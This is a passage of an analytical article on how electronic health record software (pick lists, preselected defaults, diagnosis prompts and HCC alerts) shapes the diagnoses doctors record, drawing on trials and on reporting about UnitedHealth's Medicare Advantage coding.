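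Other increases are harder to judge, such as the 52 percent rise in codes for diseases of the retina and the layer behind it. The hospital may have been treating more patients for macular degeneration, and Kortüm and colleagues suggest that meticulous doctors had also begun to record early forms that needed no treatment. The researchers counted codes but did not check them against the patients' eyes or charts.

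The increase in recorded diagnoses cannot be credited to the list of 50 common conditions, because too much else changed at the same time. Entering a diagnosis became mandatory for the treating physician, which could have raised the count regardless of the screen design. Senior doctors became involved in closing cases, and staff received training on the new system, though none of it dealt specifically with coding. Kortüm and colleagues did not report how often doctors pressed each button. They think the search engine explains the greater variety of diagnoses, which is plausible, because a list of common conditions should not lead doctors to rarer ones.

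The copy button may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of patient. Scheduled patients are more likely to have been there before, so they have more diagnoses to copy. Their number of recorded diagnoses rose by 0.37 per case, compared with 0.07 in the emergency unit. Without data on the buttons, this explanation is only a guess. The doctors had no financial reason to add diagnoses, because the number did not affect what the hospital earned from an outpatient.

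### A drop-down list on Norwegian death certificates

Norway is a second case without payment. Its physicians wrote causes of death by hand until an online form became available in 2018. As they type in the form, a drop-down menu of ICD-10 diagnoses appears, but they can still enter free text. Eng, Sveen and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction of electronic death notification in Norway*, compared diabetes deaths in 2017, when every certificate was on paper, with those in 2022, when physicians submitted 95 percent of all certificates online. The share assigned to unspecified or other diabetes, rather than type 1 or type 2, fell from 53 to 9 percent.

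A more specific code is not always more accurate. A physician who didn't know which type of diabetes a patient had could write "diabetes" on paper but, given a menu of types, may simply pick one. The study used registry data and did not check the choices against medical records. The pandemic also occurred between the two years, and deaths from diabetes rose sharply.

Eng and colleagues considered whether physicians might favor the first diagnoses in the menu, a tendency called position bias. Type 1 diabetes is listed above type 2, so if physicians had often stopped at the top, the type 1 death rate should have grown much faster than the type 2 rate. But the two rates rose by similar proportions from 2019 to 2022. Among men, the type 1 rate rose by 133 percent and the type 2 rate by 121 percent, and among women they rose by 88 and 100 percent. To limit the bias, the designers had made the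 menu show all the diagnoses in the relevant chapter, so the comparison provides little evidence about menus that show only five.

The online form also added a fourth line to the chain of events leading to death, which had an unintended effect. In deaths from other causes, physicians recorded diabetes on a fourth line 159 times in 2022, compared with once in 2017, when someone had drawn the line by hand on a paper form. Most of these entries probably belonged in the separate box for contributing conditions, and the share of certificates that listed diabetes there fell from 74 to 68 percent.

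### Diagnoses carried over from earlier visits

Copying a diagnosis from the problem list saves the doctor from searching for a chronic illness again at every visit and can prevent omissions, but it also repeats any errors in the list. Senior, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage*, describe the problem lists at Duke University's health system as overloaded with duplicates, conflicting entries and diagnoses that no longer applied. Asensio Blasco and colleagues report that clinicians at a Barcelona hospital had rarely updated the old lists. The hospital's new software prioritizes problems linked to a clinical action in the previous 14 months.

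Copying diagnoses from an earlier visit can overstate or understate how ill a patient is. If the 80-year-old man's doctor records pneumonia when he visits after his hospital stay, then copies that visit's diagnoses six months later, she bills for an infection that has cleared up. If she copies "type 2 diabetes without complications" for the fifth year running, she leaves out his nerve damage again. None of these studies measured how often either error happens, and the Munich figures do not distinguish copied diagnoses from newly entered ones.

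### What happens when the software ticks the box

Better-controlled evidence comes from orders for tests, drugs and monitoring. Until the fall of 2017, the order set that medical residents used to admit patients at one academic medical center had telemetry, which is remote heart monitoring, already selected. Residents ordered telemetry for 79.1 percent of patients in the 8.5 months before the hospital removed the preselection and for 21.3 percent in the 7.5 months after. Two other order sets served as controls. According to *Effect of Default Order Set Settings on Telemetry Ordering*, an early report on the same change, one had telemetry preselected throughout and the other never did. Telemetry ordering did not change meaningfully with either, so a general campaign against unnecessary monitoring probably does not explain the drop.

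When another hospital turned on a default meant to prompt doctors to order a platelet count after a transfusion, the share of patients who got the order rose from 7 percent to 59.4 percent. It fell to 7.5 percent when the hospital turned the default off. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023) include this study in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital software changes that work without pop-up alerts. All nine changes to defaults in the review shifted what doctors ordered. But Raban and colleagues rated only one of the 18 studies at low risk of bias, and the changes concerned orders and care, not diagnosis codes.

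Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013), in *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, asked 72 providers at a pediatric hospital to write admission orders for six fictitious children. For two children no laboratory tests were preselected, for two every test was, and for two only the tests that pediatric experts recommended were. The order of the cases and designs varied between participants. With everything preselected, the providers ordered more tests and added more than $70 to the cost of an admission. With the experts' selection, they ordered about as many tests as with none preselected, but more of them were the recommended ones.

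### Position and grouping

Moving an entry up a list seems to have a smaller effect than preselecting it. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, often ordered a CT scan of the abdomen when they wanted the abdomen and pelvis, apparently because "CT abdomen" came first in the alphabetical list. The hospital added a space before the slash in "CT abdomen/pelvis", which moved that entry to the top. Grouse, Waung and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral "nudges" in the electronic health record to reduce waste and misuse*, report that staff had to convert 523 of 5,198 orders to the wider scan before the change and 237 of 5,192 after it. The share of correct orders rose by 4 to 5 percentage points when the change took effect.

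That measure counts errors in one direction only. If some doctors now took the top entry and scanned the pelvis unnecessarily, nobody converted the order, so the error was not counted. Grouse and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check for this. A hospital would have the same problem if it moved a higher-weighted code to the top of a list and then counted only the omissions it had prevented.

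The way a menu groups treatments also affects which ones providers choose. Researchers sent seven written cases of respiratory infection to primary care providers around Chicago, and 84 answered. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned one of two menus with the same treatments. One listed the more aggressive drugs individually and grouped the milder ones under a single entry, and the other did the reverse. Providers chose an aggressive treatment 11.5 percentage points less often when those drugs shared an entry (confidence interval 2.9 to 20.1).

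Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, tested why the grouping of menu items affects what people choose, using members of the public. In one experiment, people choosing among movies, books, magazines and charities picked items from a category 36 percentage points more often when the menu listed its items separately. Everyone had to write out the chosen item, so the effort was the same in both versions. Further experiments suggested that people read a separate listing as a sign of what others usually choose. If doctors do the same, they would take a menu with four lines for diabetes with complications and one for everything else as a sign that complications are the usual case.

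### From orders to diagnoses

None of these trials randomized a list of diagnoses. No published experiment seems to have given different groups of physicians different list orders or preselected diagnoses and then checked the resulting codes against the charts. The psychosis study comes closest, because the codes attached to its phrases changed on a known date, but it didn't check the codes against the charts.

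Defaults probably affect diagnoses less than the results for orders suggest. Leaving telemetry ticked adds a cost and some false alarms, but a doctor who leaves a false diagnosis ticked signs a false statement about the patient. She would probably notice "heart failure" in the record of a man with a healthy heart. She is less likely to notice "without complications" after "type 2 diabetes", because the diagnosis is broadly right and she can close the visit. Lists and defaults should therefore have the most effect on choices between closely related codes, which can differ in payment, as the malnutrition codes did.

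An experiment on list order would need little programming. Grouse and colleagues estimate that adding the extra space in the CT order took three hours of staff time, including discussions. Checking the codes would take far more work, since experts would have to read the charts without knowing which list the doctor had seen.

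## Prompts that suggest a missing diagnosis

A pick list affects a doctor only once she starts looking for a diagnosis, but other software compares the diagnoses on record with the rest of the chart and suggests any that seem to be missing. Researchers have mostly tested these prompts as a way to complete the problem list, the list of a patient's conditions in the electronic record. A new entry on that list reaches an insurer only if someone adds it to a visit's diagnoses, as doctors often do with chronic illnesses. Health plans and medical groups also use prompts to find diagnoses that raise payment, but researchers in the main trials chose conditions for their clinical importance.

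Problem lists often omit diagnoses. *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support* (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2012) reports that in one network the list included the condition for 78.5 percent of patients with breast cancer, 61.9 percent of those with diabetes and only 4.7 percent of those with kidney failure or insufficiency. Doctors who find the lists incomplete may stop updating them, which makes the lists worse for the next doctor. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023) calls this a tragedy of the commons, based on earlier observations of and interviews with 63 clinicians.

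### How a rule infers a diagnosis

A rule checks other parts of the chart for evidence of a disease. For example, a patient who takes metformin and has an HbA1c of 9.2 percent, a high result on a test of average blood sugar, very probably has diabetes. If diabetes is not on his problem list, the software can suggest it to his doctor.

For the 2012 trial, Wright and colleagues wrote rules to identify patients with 17 conditions. They searched patient records for drugs and test results that tended to occur with each condition, then drafted and tested several versions of each rule. The final rules used drugs, test results, vital signs and past billing codes. The researchers preferred rules with few false alarms, even if those rules missed some patients. In a validation sample, an average of 91.7 percent of the patients a rule identified had the condition, and the rules identified 83.9 percent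 of the patients who had it.

Some diseases, such as asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), share many treatments, so the software could detect that a patient had one of them but not which one, and it suggested them as a pair. It made no suggestion if the patient's list already contained the condition or a synonym. It could still make one if the list contained only a related entry, such as suggesting kidney insufficiency for a patient with "nephropathy" on his list.

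### Accepting, overriding and ignoring

The software in the 2012 trial checked the chart when a doctor saved a typed note or reviewed a dictated one. If it found a likely gap, it opened a window listing the suspected conditions, with a reason and a pre-ticked box for each. If the doctor accepted a suggestion, the software added the condition to the problem list, and she could choose a more specific term. If she overrode it, the software did not make that suggestion again during the study. If she ignored it, the list stayed the same and the suggestion reappeared with the next note about that patient.

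A wrong suggestion therefore kept returning until someone rejected it. Suppose the software suggests heart failure for the 80-year-old man, who doesn't have it. His doctor can ignore the suggestion at five visits, but if she accepts it without checking at the sixth, the diagnosis goes on his list and stays there until someone removes it. Repetition also gives her more chances to accept a correct suggestion. The trial's acceptance rate includes suggestions that doctors accepted only after seeing them several times.

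During the six-month trial, doctors accepted 7,011 of 17,043 suggestions, or 41.1 percent, and overrode 3,604. They left the other 6,400 or so, more than a third, unanswered.

### Two randomized trials

The 2012 trial took place in 11 primary care practices affiliated with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Wright and colleagues divided the practices into 28 clinical areas and randomly chose 14 to receive the prompts. The 2023 trial covered four health systems that used three record systems. It tested rules for 12 heart, lung and blood diseases and randomized individual clinicians. The software ran the same rules for the control group and logged each suggestion without showing it, so the researchers could see how often doctors added the missing diagnoses unprompted.

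| | 2012 trial | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions to the prompted group | 17,043 | 288,832 |
| Share accepted | 41.1% | 22.1% |
| Length of each period | 6 months | 1 year |
| Problems the prompted group added, before and during | 3,230 and 10,016 | 17,655 and 75,088 |
| Problems the control group added, before and during | 3,597 and 3,739 | 16,132 and 15,007 |

In the 2012 trial, the number of recorded problems tripled relative to the control group, with an odds ratio of 3.4 after adjustment for trends over time. The increase was statistically significant for 13 of the 17 conditions and largest for kidney failure and insufficiency, which doctors had previously recorded least completely.

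Doctors entered 70.4 percent of the prompted group's new problems, about 7,050, through the window. They added the remaining 2,970 or so in the usual way, slightly fewer than the 3,230 they had added in the six months before. If the prompted group had followed the control group's trend, it would have added about 3,360 problems without prompts. So doctors would probably have recorded only about 400 of the problems entered through the window anyway.

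The larger 2023 trial found the same effect. Clinicians in the prompted group filled 22.1 percent of the gaps, compared with 2.3 percent in the control group, which saw no suggestions. After adjustment for the previous year, the prompted group added 4.6 times as many problems as the control group. Acceptance ranged from 9.3 percent for heart attack to 32.6 percent for high cholesterol.

Doctors still did not add the suggested diagnosis in most cases. Wright and colleagues expected a higher acceptance rate in 2023 because the rules had raised few false alarms in early testing. They suggest that doctors may not have read the prompts, may not have considered the problem list their job, or may have ignored the prompts because they already received so many alerts. In a separate study, they paid medical residents $1.45 per chart to confirm whether patients on a computer-generated list had lost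 their spleen. That worked at least twice as well as a prompt during the visit.

The four health systems designed their own prompts. Mass General Brigham's interrupted doctors when they opened a chart and let them add the diagnosis from the alert, while Vanderbilt's did neither. With only four sites and so many differences among them, the researchers could not work out which features mattered. The design may also explain part of the drop from 41.1 to 22.1 percent, since the 2012 software ticked the boxes in advance and appeared right after the doctor finished a note.

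### Were the added diagnoses correct?

For the 2012 trial, a member of the research team checked 1,178 accepted suggestions against patients' notes and counted a diagnosis as accurate if any stored physician note mentioned it. By that standard, 89.8 percent were accurate, after weighting for how often each part of a rule had triggered a prompt. The rest included some apparent errors and patients close to a diagnosis, such as people with pre-diabetes. Other patients had test results that met the criteria for a disease no doctor had discussed in the notes, so some of them may have had it.

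A mention in a note is a fairly weak test of accuracy, because a doctor may have written it after accepting the suggestion. This test also cannot reveal mistakes in the notes themselves. Wright and colleagues (2023) did not check accuracy, although they believe most of the added diagnoses were right.

The accepted suggestions were about as accurate as the rules had been in the validation sample (91.7 percent). If doctors had mainly turned down wrong suggestions, the accepted ones should have been clearly more accurate. But the validation sample probably included patients whose lists already named the disease, who are easier cases than the patients who triggered prompts, so doctors may have rejected some errors. Even so, many of the suggestions they ignored were probably correct, so an acceptance rate, whether low or high, does not show whether a tool is right.

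### Fuller lists and the quality of care

Complete problem lists should in theory help patients, because other doctors can see their diagnoses and reminder software can work out which tests are due. Earlier observational research found that patients with heart failure were more likely to receive recommended drugs if the diagnosis was on their problem list. But doctors who keep careful lists may also prescribe more carefully, so this finding does not establish that the list made the difference.

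The 2023 trial at Mass General Brigham randomized the prompts, so Wright and colleagues could compare the two groups on HEDIS measures, a standard American set of quality measures that includes blood pressure control and cholesterol testing. One of the 17 comparisons was significant at the usual threshold, about what chance alone would produce, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

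The comparisons could have missed a small benefit for some diseases. They included every patient who triggered a suggestion, whether or not the doctor accepted it, which would dilute any benefit from the accepted suggestions. Across the four systems, doctors added only 10.8 percent of the suggested diagnoses of coronary artery disease, and the comparisons for that disease had at most about 1,100 patients in each group.

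High cholesterol provides a better test because doctors accepted about a third of the suggestions and each group had roughly 30,000 patients. In the prompted group, 84.4 percent of patients took a cholesterol-lowering drug, compared with 84.3 percent in the control group. Many of these patients were already getting the treatment that a fuller diagnosis list was supposed to encourage. The rules inferred diseases partly from prescriptions, a method that mostly finds patients whose doctors already know about the disease.

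Wright and colleagues also note that many gaps remained and that doctors at Mass General Brigham often declined the reminders that a fuller list could trigger. The prompts added problems to the list but never removed outdated ones, so a longer list was not necessarily easier to use.

### Prompts tied to a drug order

Doctors accept suggestions much more often when they are ordering a drug. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* describes software that, for example, offered diabetes as a diagnosis when a doctor ordered metformin and diabetes was not on the patient's problem list. The doctor could select the diagnosis, ignore the alert or cancel the order. *Computerized physician order entry of medications and clinical decision support* (Galanter, Hier and colleagues, 2010) reports on an early version at a 450-bed teaching hospital, where 76 percent of alerts led to a new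 problem on the list and expert reviewers judged 95 percent of the additions accurate.

Larger hospital systems later adopted the idea. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) describes two designs. At three NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, the order form gained a required field listing diagnoses that would justify the drug. Doctors could click "not applicable" and type a reason that was not on the list, but they could not complete the order with the field empty. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, a pop-up interrupted senior physicians when they ordered any of 206 drugs.

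For every 100,000 orders with no matching diagnosis on the list, doctors added 19,873 problems before the alerts began and 65,325 after. Lambert's study was not randomized, but the rate jumped when the alerts started, which makes another cause unlikely. Chart reviewers judged 88 percent of the added problems accurate at NewYork-Presbyterian and 90 percent at Northwestern. At those rates, doctors would add about 65 diagnoses per 100 such orders, of which about 58 would be correct and 7 wrong. They would have added about 20 of the 65 without any alert.

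These prompts probably succeed because they appear when the doctor has the reason for the drug in mind, and because she has to deal with them to complete the order. Having to respond may also cause some of the errors, since picking a listed diagnosis is quicker than typing another one. Lambert's team also limited the alerts to drugs with few uses. A drug that doctors prescribe for ten conditions would produce a long list and more wrong choices.

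At Northwestern, each suggested diagnosis was linked to a billing code as well as to the problem list. The code took effect only if someone later moved the diagnosis to the list for the visit, and Lambert did not measure how often that happened.

### A reminder that suggests nothing

From February 2008, doctors in the public primary care service of Vantaa, Finland, saw a pop-up when they tried to close a visit without a diagnosis code. It only flagged the empty field, and doctors could continue by confirming that they were sure. Doctors in the service's emergency department had no financial incentive to enter codes, according to Lehto, Pitkälä and colleagues (2021) in *The influence of electronic reminders on recording diagnoses*.

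The share of emergency visits with a recorded diagnosis rose from 41.2 percent in the six years before an electronic reminder was introduced in 2008 to 86.3 percent in the six years after. The companion study, *Do electronic reminders alter recorded diagnoses in primary care office-hours practices*, reports a rise from 39.7 to 87.2 percent at ordinary daytime visits. The reminder cost less than 10,000 euros. There was no control group, but the monthly rate in the emergency department had been flat for years and then rose by about 3.6 percentage points a month during the reminder's first year.

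The mix of diagnoses also changed. The share of daytime visits with a code for type 2 diabetes rose fourfold after the reminder, from 0.54 to 2.20 percent, while the share with any code only doubled. Colds and other upper respiratory infections fell from 11.1 to 8.1 percent of recorded diagnoses. Doctors seem to have skipped the code more often for chronic illnesses than for acute infections, so the earlier records made chronic illness look rarer than it was. Some of the increase in diabetes codes may reflect a real rise in the disease, because the study covered 13 years.

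In the emergency department, symptoms such as abdominal pain or fatigue rose from 11.3 to 19.3 percent of recorded diagnoses. Some doctors who were unsure of the cause may have recorded the symptom where they had previously left the field blank. Others may have picked a vague code to get past the pop-up. Lehto and colleagues counted codes without comparing them with the notes, so they cannot tell how often each happened. Recorded alcohol-related diagnoses also rose, from about 209 to 885 a year, although the department was seeing fewer patients.

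### Software that reads the note

Rules based on drugs and test results miss anything a doctor has written only in prose. University College London Hospitals tested a tool called MiADE, which reads the note when the doctor saves it and displays standard diagnosis terms beside the text. The doctor can add these to the record with a few clicks. MiADE matches words against a dictionary with the help of small neural networks and does not use a large language model. It does not interrupt, and doctors have to switch it on to get suggestions.

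In *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (McErlean, Ross and colleagues, 2026), 24 of the 85 clinicians recruited used the tool. The average number of weekly users fell from 5.6 in the first five weeks to 1.4 after that. Clinicians who already entered diagnoses in the structured fields preferred to keep doing so, while those who normally wrote everything as free text found MiADE more helpful.

At first MiADE suggested symptoms and other findings as well as diagnoses, and one item from outside the headed sections of the note. After a focus group, the developers limited it to diagnoses under a relevant heading, such as "Problem list". Outpatient clinicians accepted 155 of 719 suggestions (21.6 percent) in the first seven weeks, before the change, and 274 of 356 (77.0 percent) in the more than ten months after it. They accepted fewer suggestions per week after the change, mainly because fewer people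 were using the tool. McErlean and colleagues did not measure how many correct diagnoses the change removed along with the poor suggestions.

After MiADE went live, the participating clinicians recorded 23.7 percent more diagnoses per outpatient visit, after adjustment for time and for differences between clinicians. The tool probably explains little of that increase. Only 14 of the 40 outpatient clinicians received suggestions, and the other 26 increased their recording by about the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.81 diagnoses per visit. Among the 14 users, the average rose from 0.81 to 1.03, which amounts to about 780 more diagnoses than at the old rate. Only 429 diagnoses came through MiADE. The study had no control group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes. Clinicians who had volunteered for a study of diagnosis recording may have paid more attention to recording diagnoses.

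Recording did not improve in the inpatient wards. The share of billing diagnoses at discharge with a matching entry on the problem list was 8.9 percent before MiADE and 5.1 percent afterwards. Few inpatient doctors used the tool, and most who did were trainees who moved to another team every four to six months.

### When a prompt asks for a reason

Prompts that ask a doctor to justify an antibiotic are meant to reduce unnecessary prescriptions. But the justification is often a diagnosis, so a doctor can satisfy the prompt by changing the diagnosis and still prescribing the drug. For example, the doctor might record a sinus infection for a patient who has a viral chest cold. Researchers call this diagnostic shifting.

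Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, looked for clinicians changing diagnoses to avoid an alert in a randomized pilot trial with 28 primary care clinicians in Chicago. Half of them saw an alert if they ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one. The alert prompted them for a written reason, which other clinicians could see in the patient's chart. If they wrote nothing, the software recorded that they had given no justification. They could avoid the alert by choosing a diagnosis for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate.

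Persell and colleagues compared the mix of respiratory diagnoses in the year before the trial with the mix during it and found no sign that clinicians had shifted their diagnoses. This is only mildly reassuring, because inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across the whole trial, including among clinicians who received no intervention, and the alert had no detectable effect of its own. If clinicians had already decided to prescribe less, they had little reason to change the diagnoses they recorded.

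Evidence from quality measurement is less comforting. *Visit complexity, diagnostic uncertainty, and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough* cites research by Roth and colleagues on a HEDIS measure that tracked antibiotics for acute bronchitis. After the measure was introduced, doctors used another code, previously rare, much more often, and they prescribed antibiotics more often under that code. A performance measure is not a prompt, but both give doctors a reason to avoid a particular diagnosis. *Implementing with intention*, an article on measuring antibiotic use, recommends a measure that counts all respiratory diagnoses together, so that doctors gain nothing by recording a different one. According to *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing*, few studies of feedback to prescribers have checked whether doctors shift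 from one diagnosis to another.

A required reason can also come from a default. At a health system with 17 hospitals, a doctor who orders an antibiotic for a suspected infection must name its source, such as the lungs or the urinary tract. *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use* reports that the hospitals' order sets preselect the source, so a doctor who uses one can complete the required field without thinking about the source.

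Some researchers want prompts to change the recorded diagnosis. *Estimating the burden of vaccine-preventable lower respiratory tract disease*, a study protocol, notes that British general practitioners often record "cough" when they suspect a chest infection. In the study, respiratory symptoms or an antibiotic prescription trigger a prompt that asks whether the doctor suspects a lower respiratory tract infection. If so, the doctor picks a diagnosis from a drop-down list. The new codes may well be more accurate than "cough", but the number of recorded chest infections in those practices would rise even if no more people fell ill.

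## Prompts for diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage payments

Medical groups and insurers also use prompts that list only the conditions that raise a patient's risk score. Clinicians call these HCC alerts, after Medicare's hierarchical condition categories.

Few diagnoses can appear in prompts for conditions that raise Medicare Advantage payments. Millstein (2026), in *The hidden clinical cost of HCC coding in primary care*, puts the codes that count toward these payments at about 7,700, or roughly one in nine. Even a lifelong illness counts only if a clinician records it again each year, so the software brings back last year's diagnoses whether or not the patient's condition has changed. Some versions also require the doctor to answer every item before moving on.

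Hospitals and clinics use these alerts because some of their own contracts depend on the same scores. *What is Risk Adjustment (or Capture)?* (2024), a guide for clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), explains that UCSF's spending target is multiplied by its patients' average risk score, so UCSF can spend more before missing the target when its patients look sicker.

### How a hospital's alert works

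Houston Methodist's *HCC BPA* (2020), a tip sheet for primary care doctors at a Texas hospital system, describes an alert in the sidebar of the electronic record that lists the patient's conditions the doctor still has to address. If she doesn't open the alert, a pop-up directs her to those conditions in the section where she enters the visit's diagnoses.

An icon marks where each diagnosis came from. Some come from another provider's records and some from a claim an insurer has paid. Others are "suspected", meaning that Epic's record software inferred them from clinical information.

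The icons help because these sources are not equally reliable. A paid claim shows that someone billed for a disease, but the patient may not have it. If a vascular clinic wrongly put vascular disease on the bill for a test that turned out normal, the 80-year-old man's alert could list the disease, and his doctor would have to find the test result to discover the error. The reliability of a suspected diagnosis depends on the rule that produced it, and Houston Methodist's sheet gives no accuracy figures for its rules.

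The doctor can also write her assessment and plan inside the alert. According to the sheet, this text reaches the visit note only if she uses certain shortcuts, and the note must contain it to support billing. So the alert that suggests a diagnosis also helps her produce the documentation an auditor would look for.

At VUMC, Vanderbilt University's medical center, the alert has changed from "recommended" to "required" since September 2023 when the doctor bills for a wellness visit or a physical exam. Those visits leave more time to review old diagnoses than an urgent one does. Millstein, an internist, describes an alert that filled his screen with eight unrelated HCC diagnoses when he was 25 minutes into a 15-minute appointment with a frail woman whose blood count had dropped steeply. This is one doctor's complaint, but a doctor that far behind has little time to check eight diagnoses.

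UCSF's alert lists the HCC codes that a patient received in the previous calendar year and, for Medicare patients, prompts for each one once a year. The guide asks doctors to use it at least to remove inaccurate codes, so the alert can lower a risk score as well as raise it. It may also be the only time anyone looks at an old mistake. But the guide closes with an argument for adding codes, telling doctors that UCSF is not giving itself full credit for conditions such as severe obesity and heart failure, while a missing code for knee arthritis might not matter much. A documentation nurse also sends queries about missing diagnoses.

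None of the three systems comes with figures for how often doctors accept, ignore or remove a listed diagnosis. Independent studies comparing coding before and after a hospital turned on an HCC alert are hard to find. A vendor's count of added diagnoses would not substitute for such studies, because it would include wrong additions as well as right ones. In a 2023 study, Wright and colleagues had the software log suggestions for a control group without displaying them. The same design would work for HCC alerts if someone then checked the charts.

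### Checklists in UnitedHealth's clinics

UnitedHealth Group's prompts are the best documented, because reporters and Senate staff have read some of its internal documents. The company owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer and employs many doctors who treat its members, so it gains directly when one of those doctors records an HCC.

*UnitedHealth's Army of Doctors Helped It Boost Medicare Payments* (Weaver, Mathews and McGinty, Wall Street Journal, 2024) includes an account from Nicholas Jones, a family physician in Oregon who worked for the company. Jones said UnitedHealth often prepared a checklist of potential diagnoses before he saw a patient, and did so only for Medicare Advantage members. The software would not let him go on to his next patient until he had weighed in on each diagnosis. He said the suggestions were often irrelevant or wrong, and that he had to look up one, secondary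 hyperaldosteronism, on Google.

The software required Jones to respond to suggestions but not to accept them. Other pressures may have made declining harder. The Journal also reported that UnitedHealth's pay plans rewarded physicians for confirming diagnoses, according to *Sickness scores surged for UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage patients* in Becker's. Dozens of former doctors and employees described similar bonuses and performance reviews to the medical news site STAT, whose reporting PNHP, a physicians' group, has reposted. These accounts all come from people who had left the company. UnitedHealth replied that its practices lead to more accurate diagnoses and better health outcomes.

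The Journal's analysis of Medicare data found that when patients moved from traditional Medicare to UnitedHealth's plans and saw its doctors, their risk scores rose by an average of 55 percent in the first year. Weaver and colleagues equate this rise to every patient getting a new diagnosis of both HIV and breast cancer. Becker's reports an average rise of 30 percent across the Medicare Advantage industry.

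Part of any such rise comes from adding diagnoses that had been omitted. The 25-point gap between UnitedHealth and the industry is more informative, but it combines the effects of the checklists, the bonuses and every other method the company used. UnitedHealth's new members may also have differed from those of other insurers.

### The diagnosis cart

UnitedHealth also sends nurse practitioners to members' homes through its HouseCalls unit, which visited more than 2.7 million people in 2023. Mathews, Weaver and colleagues reviewed training documents from that year for another Journal investigation. Nurses enter their findings on a laptop or tablet, and the software automatically puts its suggested diagnoses in a "diagnosis cart". The cart works as a default if diagnoses stay in it until the nurse removes them.

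The clearest example of how the software suggested a diagnosis is secondary hyperaldosteronism, in which another disease causes high levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt and water. According to the documents, the software suggested it for patients with a history of heart failure or cirrhosis who either took certain drugs, such as diuretics, or had swelling from retained fluid. The nurse did not have to confirm the diagnosis with a laboratory test.

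The rule has some medical basis, because both diseases can raise aldosterone. But swelling is a common symptom of heart failure and diuretics are a common treatment, so the rule would probably flag most heart failure patients. The second diagnosis would then add a second payment but little information about the patient. Kristen Bell, who made home visits for HouseCalls for seven years, told the Journal that she would never have thought of the diagnosis herself. Wyatt Decker, UnitedHealth's chief physician, called the condition vastly underdiagnosed and said it was valuable to identify.

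UnitedHealth recorded one diagnosis 246,000 times after home visits between 2019 and 2021 and received $450 million for it, or about $1,800 each time. All other Medicare Advantage insurers together received $42 million from the same diagnosis after home visits. The health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage* (2024) examined 2022 data on 80,130 members for whom an insurer was paid because the diagnosis appeared in a health assessment or a linked chart review. The diagnosis came from a home assessment for 74 percent of them and from an assessment in a clinic or other facility for 3 percent.

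If Decker is right, the software found an illness that nearly everyone else missed. Blood tests on a random sample of the members would have largely settled the question, but the company has not published any.

A comparison with Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, gives a rough idea of what the software might add. A Humana spokesman told the Journal that its home-visit contractors do not use software to suggest diagnoses. Mathews and colleagues found that 39 percent of Humana's home visits produced at least one new diagnosis that raised payments and that no doctor was treating, compared with 60 percent of UnitedHealth's. The software may explain some of the 21-point difference, but so may training, the choice of patients and screening devices. For example, HouseCalls nurses tested blood flow in patients' toes to look for peripheral artery disease, and recorded that disease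 after 568,000 visits, for nearly $1.4 billion in payments. Decker attributed UnitedHealth's higher payments per visit to sicker members and effective nurses.

Some diagnoses from home visits were wrong. Weaver, McGinty and colleagues (2024) describe Gloria Lee, a retired accountant in Boston whom a HouseCalls nurse diagnosed with diabetic cataracts, a diagnosis worth up to about $2,700 a year to the insurer. A diabetes test during the same visit was negative, and her own doctor said she had never had diabetes. It is unclear from the article whether the software suggested the diagnosis. Either way, a nurse who records a complication of diabetes after a negative diabetes test has made a commission error, through inattention or under pressure to add diagnoses.

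The Journal also looked for diagnoses it could refute from claims data alone. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, it found more than 66,000 patients diagnosed with diabetic cataracts who had already had cataract surgery, which permanently removes the clouded lens. It also found about 18,000 untreated patients whose HIV diagnosis came only from their insurer. Fewer than 17 percent of patients with an insurer-only HIV diagnosis took antiretroviral drugs, compared with nearly all patients whose own doctor had made the diagnosis. UnitedHealth said that its internal data for 2022 showed a treatment rate more than three times as high, and that the pandemic had disrupted care. According to the Journal, the company's rate was low before the pandemic too.

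The Journal calculated that UnitedHealth received $8.7 billion in 2021 for diagnoses that the insurer had added and no doctor had treated. A company spokesman called the analysis "inaccurate and biased" but said that the dollar calculations appeared accurate and that the money also pays for care and lowers premiums. The sum includes diagnoses from chart reviews, in which no nurse saw a prompt. Across the industry, home visits accounted for about 30 percent of payments for such diagnoses between 2019 and 2021.

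### The Senate staff report

In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked UnitedHealth for its training manuals and the logic rules in its software. His staff received more than 50,000 pages and published a 105-page report on January 12, 2026. According to his office's *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage System*, the main finding was that the company used "aggressive strategies" to maximize its risk scores and collected more diagnoses than any other Medicare Advantage insurer.

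The documents contain the written criteria for each diagnosis, which former employees could not provide. For dementia, UnitedHealth taught that two of four signs are generally enough: an abnormal cognitive test, disorientation on examination, reported memory problems and loss of independence in daily activities. By that standard, a woman who reports memory problems and can't dress herself because of arthritis could qualify despite a normal cognitive test, so a tool can apply such criteria without technical error and still produce too many diagnoses. The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screening test.

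According to the documents, the system also preselected a diagnosis of alcohol dependence for some patients, and the provider had to replace it if another was more appropriate. Because the company told providers to record anyone with a past history of dependence as "alcohol dependence, in remission", Grassley's staff warn that an uncorrected entry could stay with the patient permanently. They do not estimate how often that happened.

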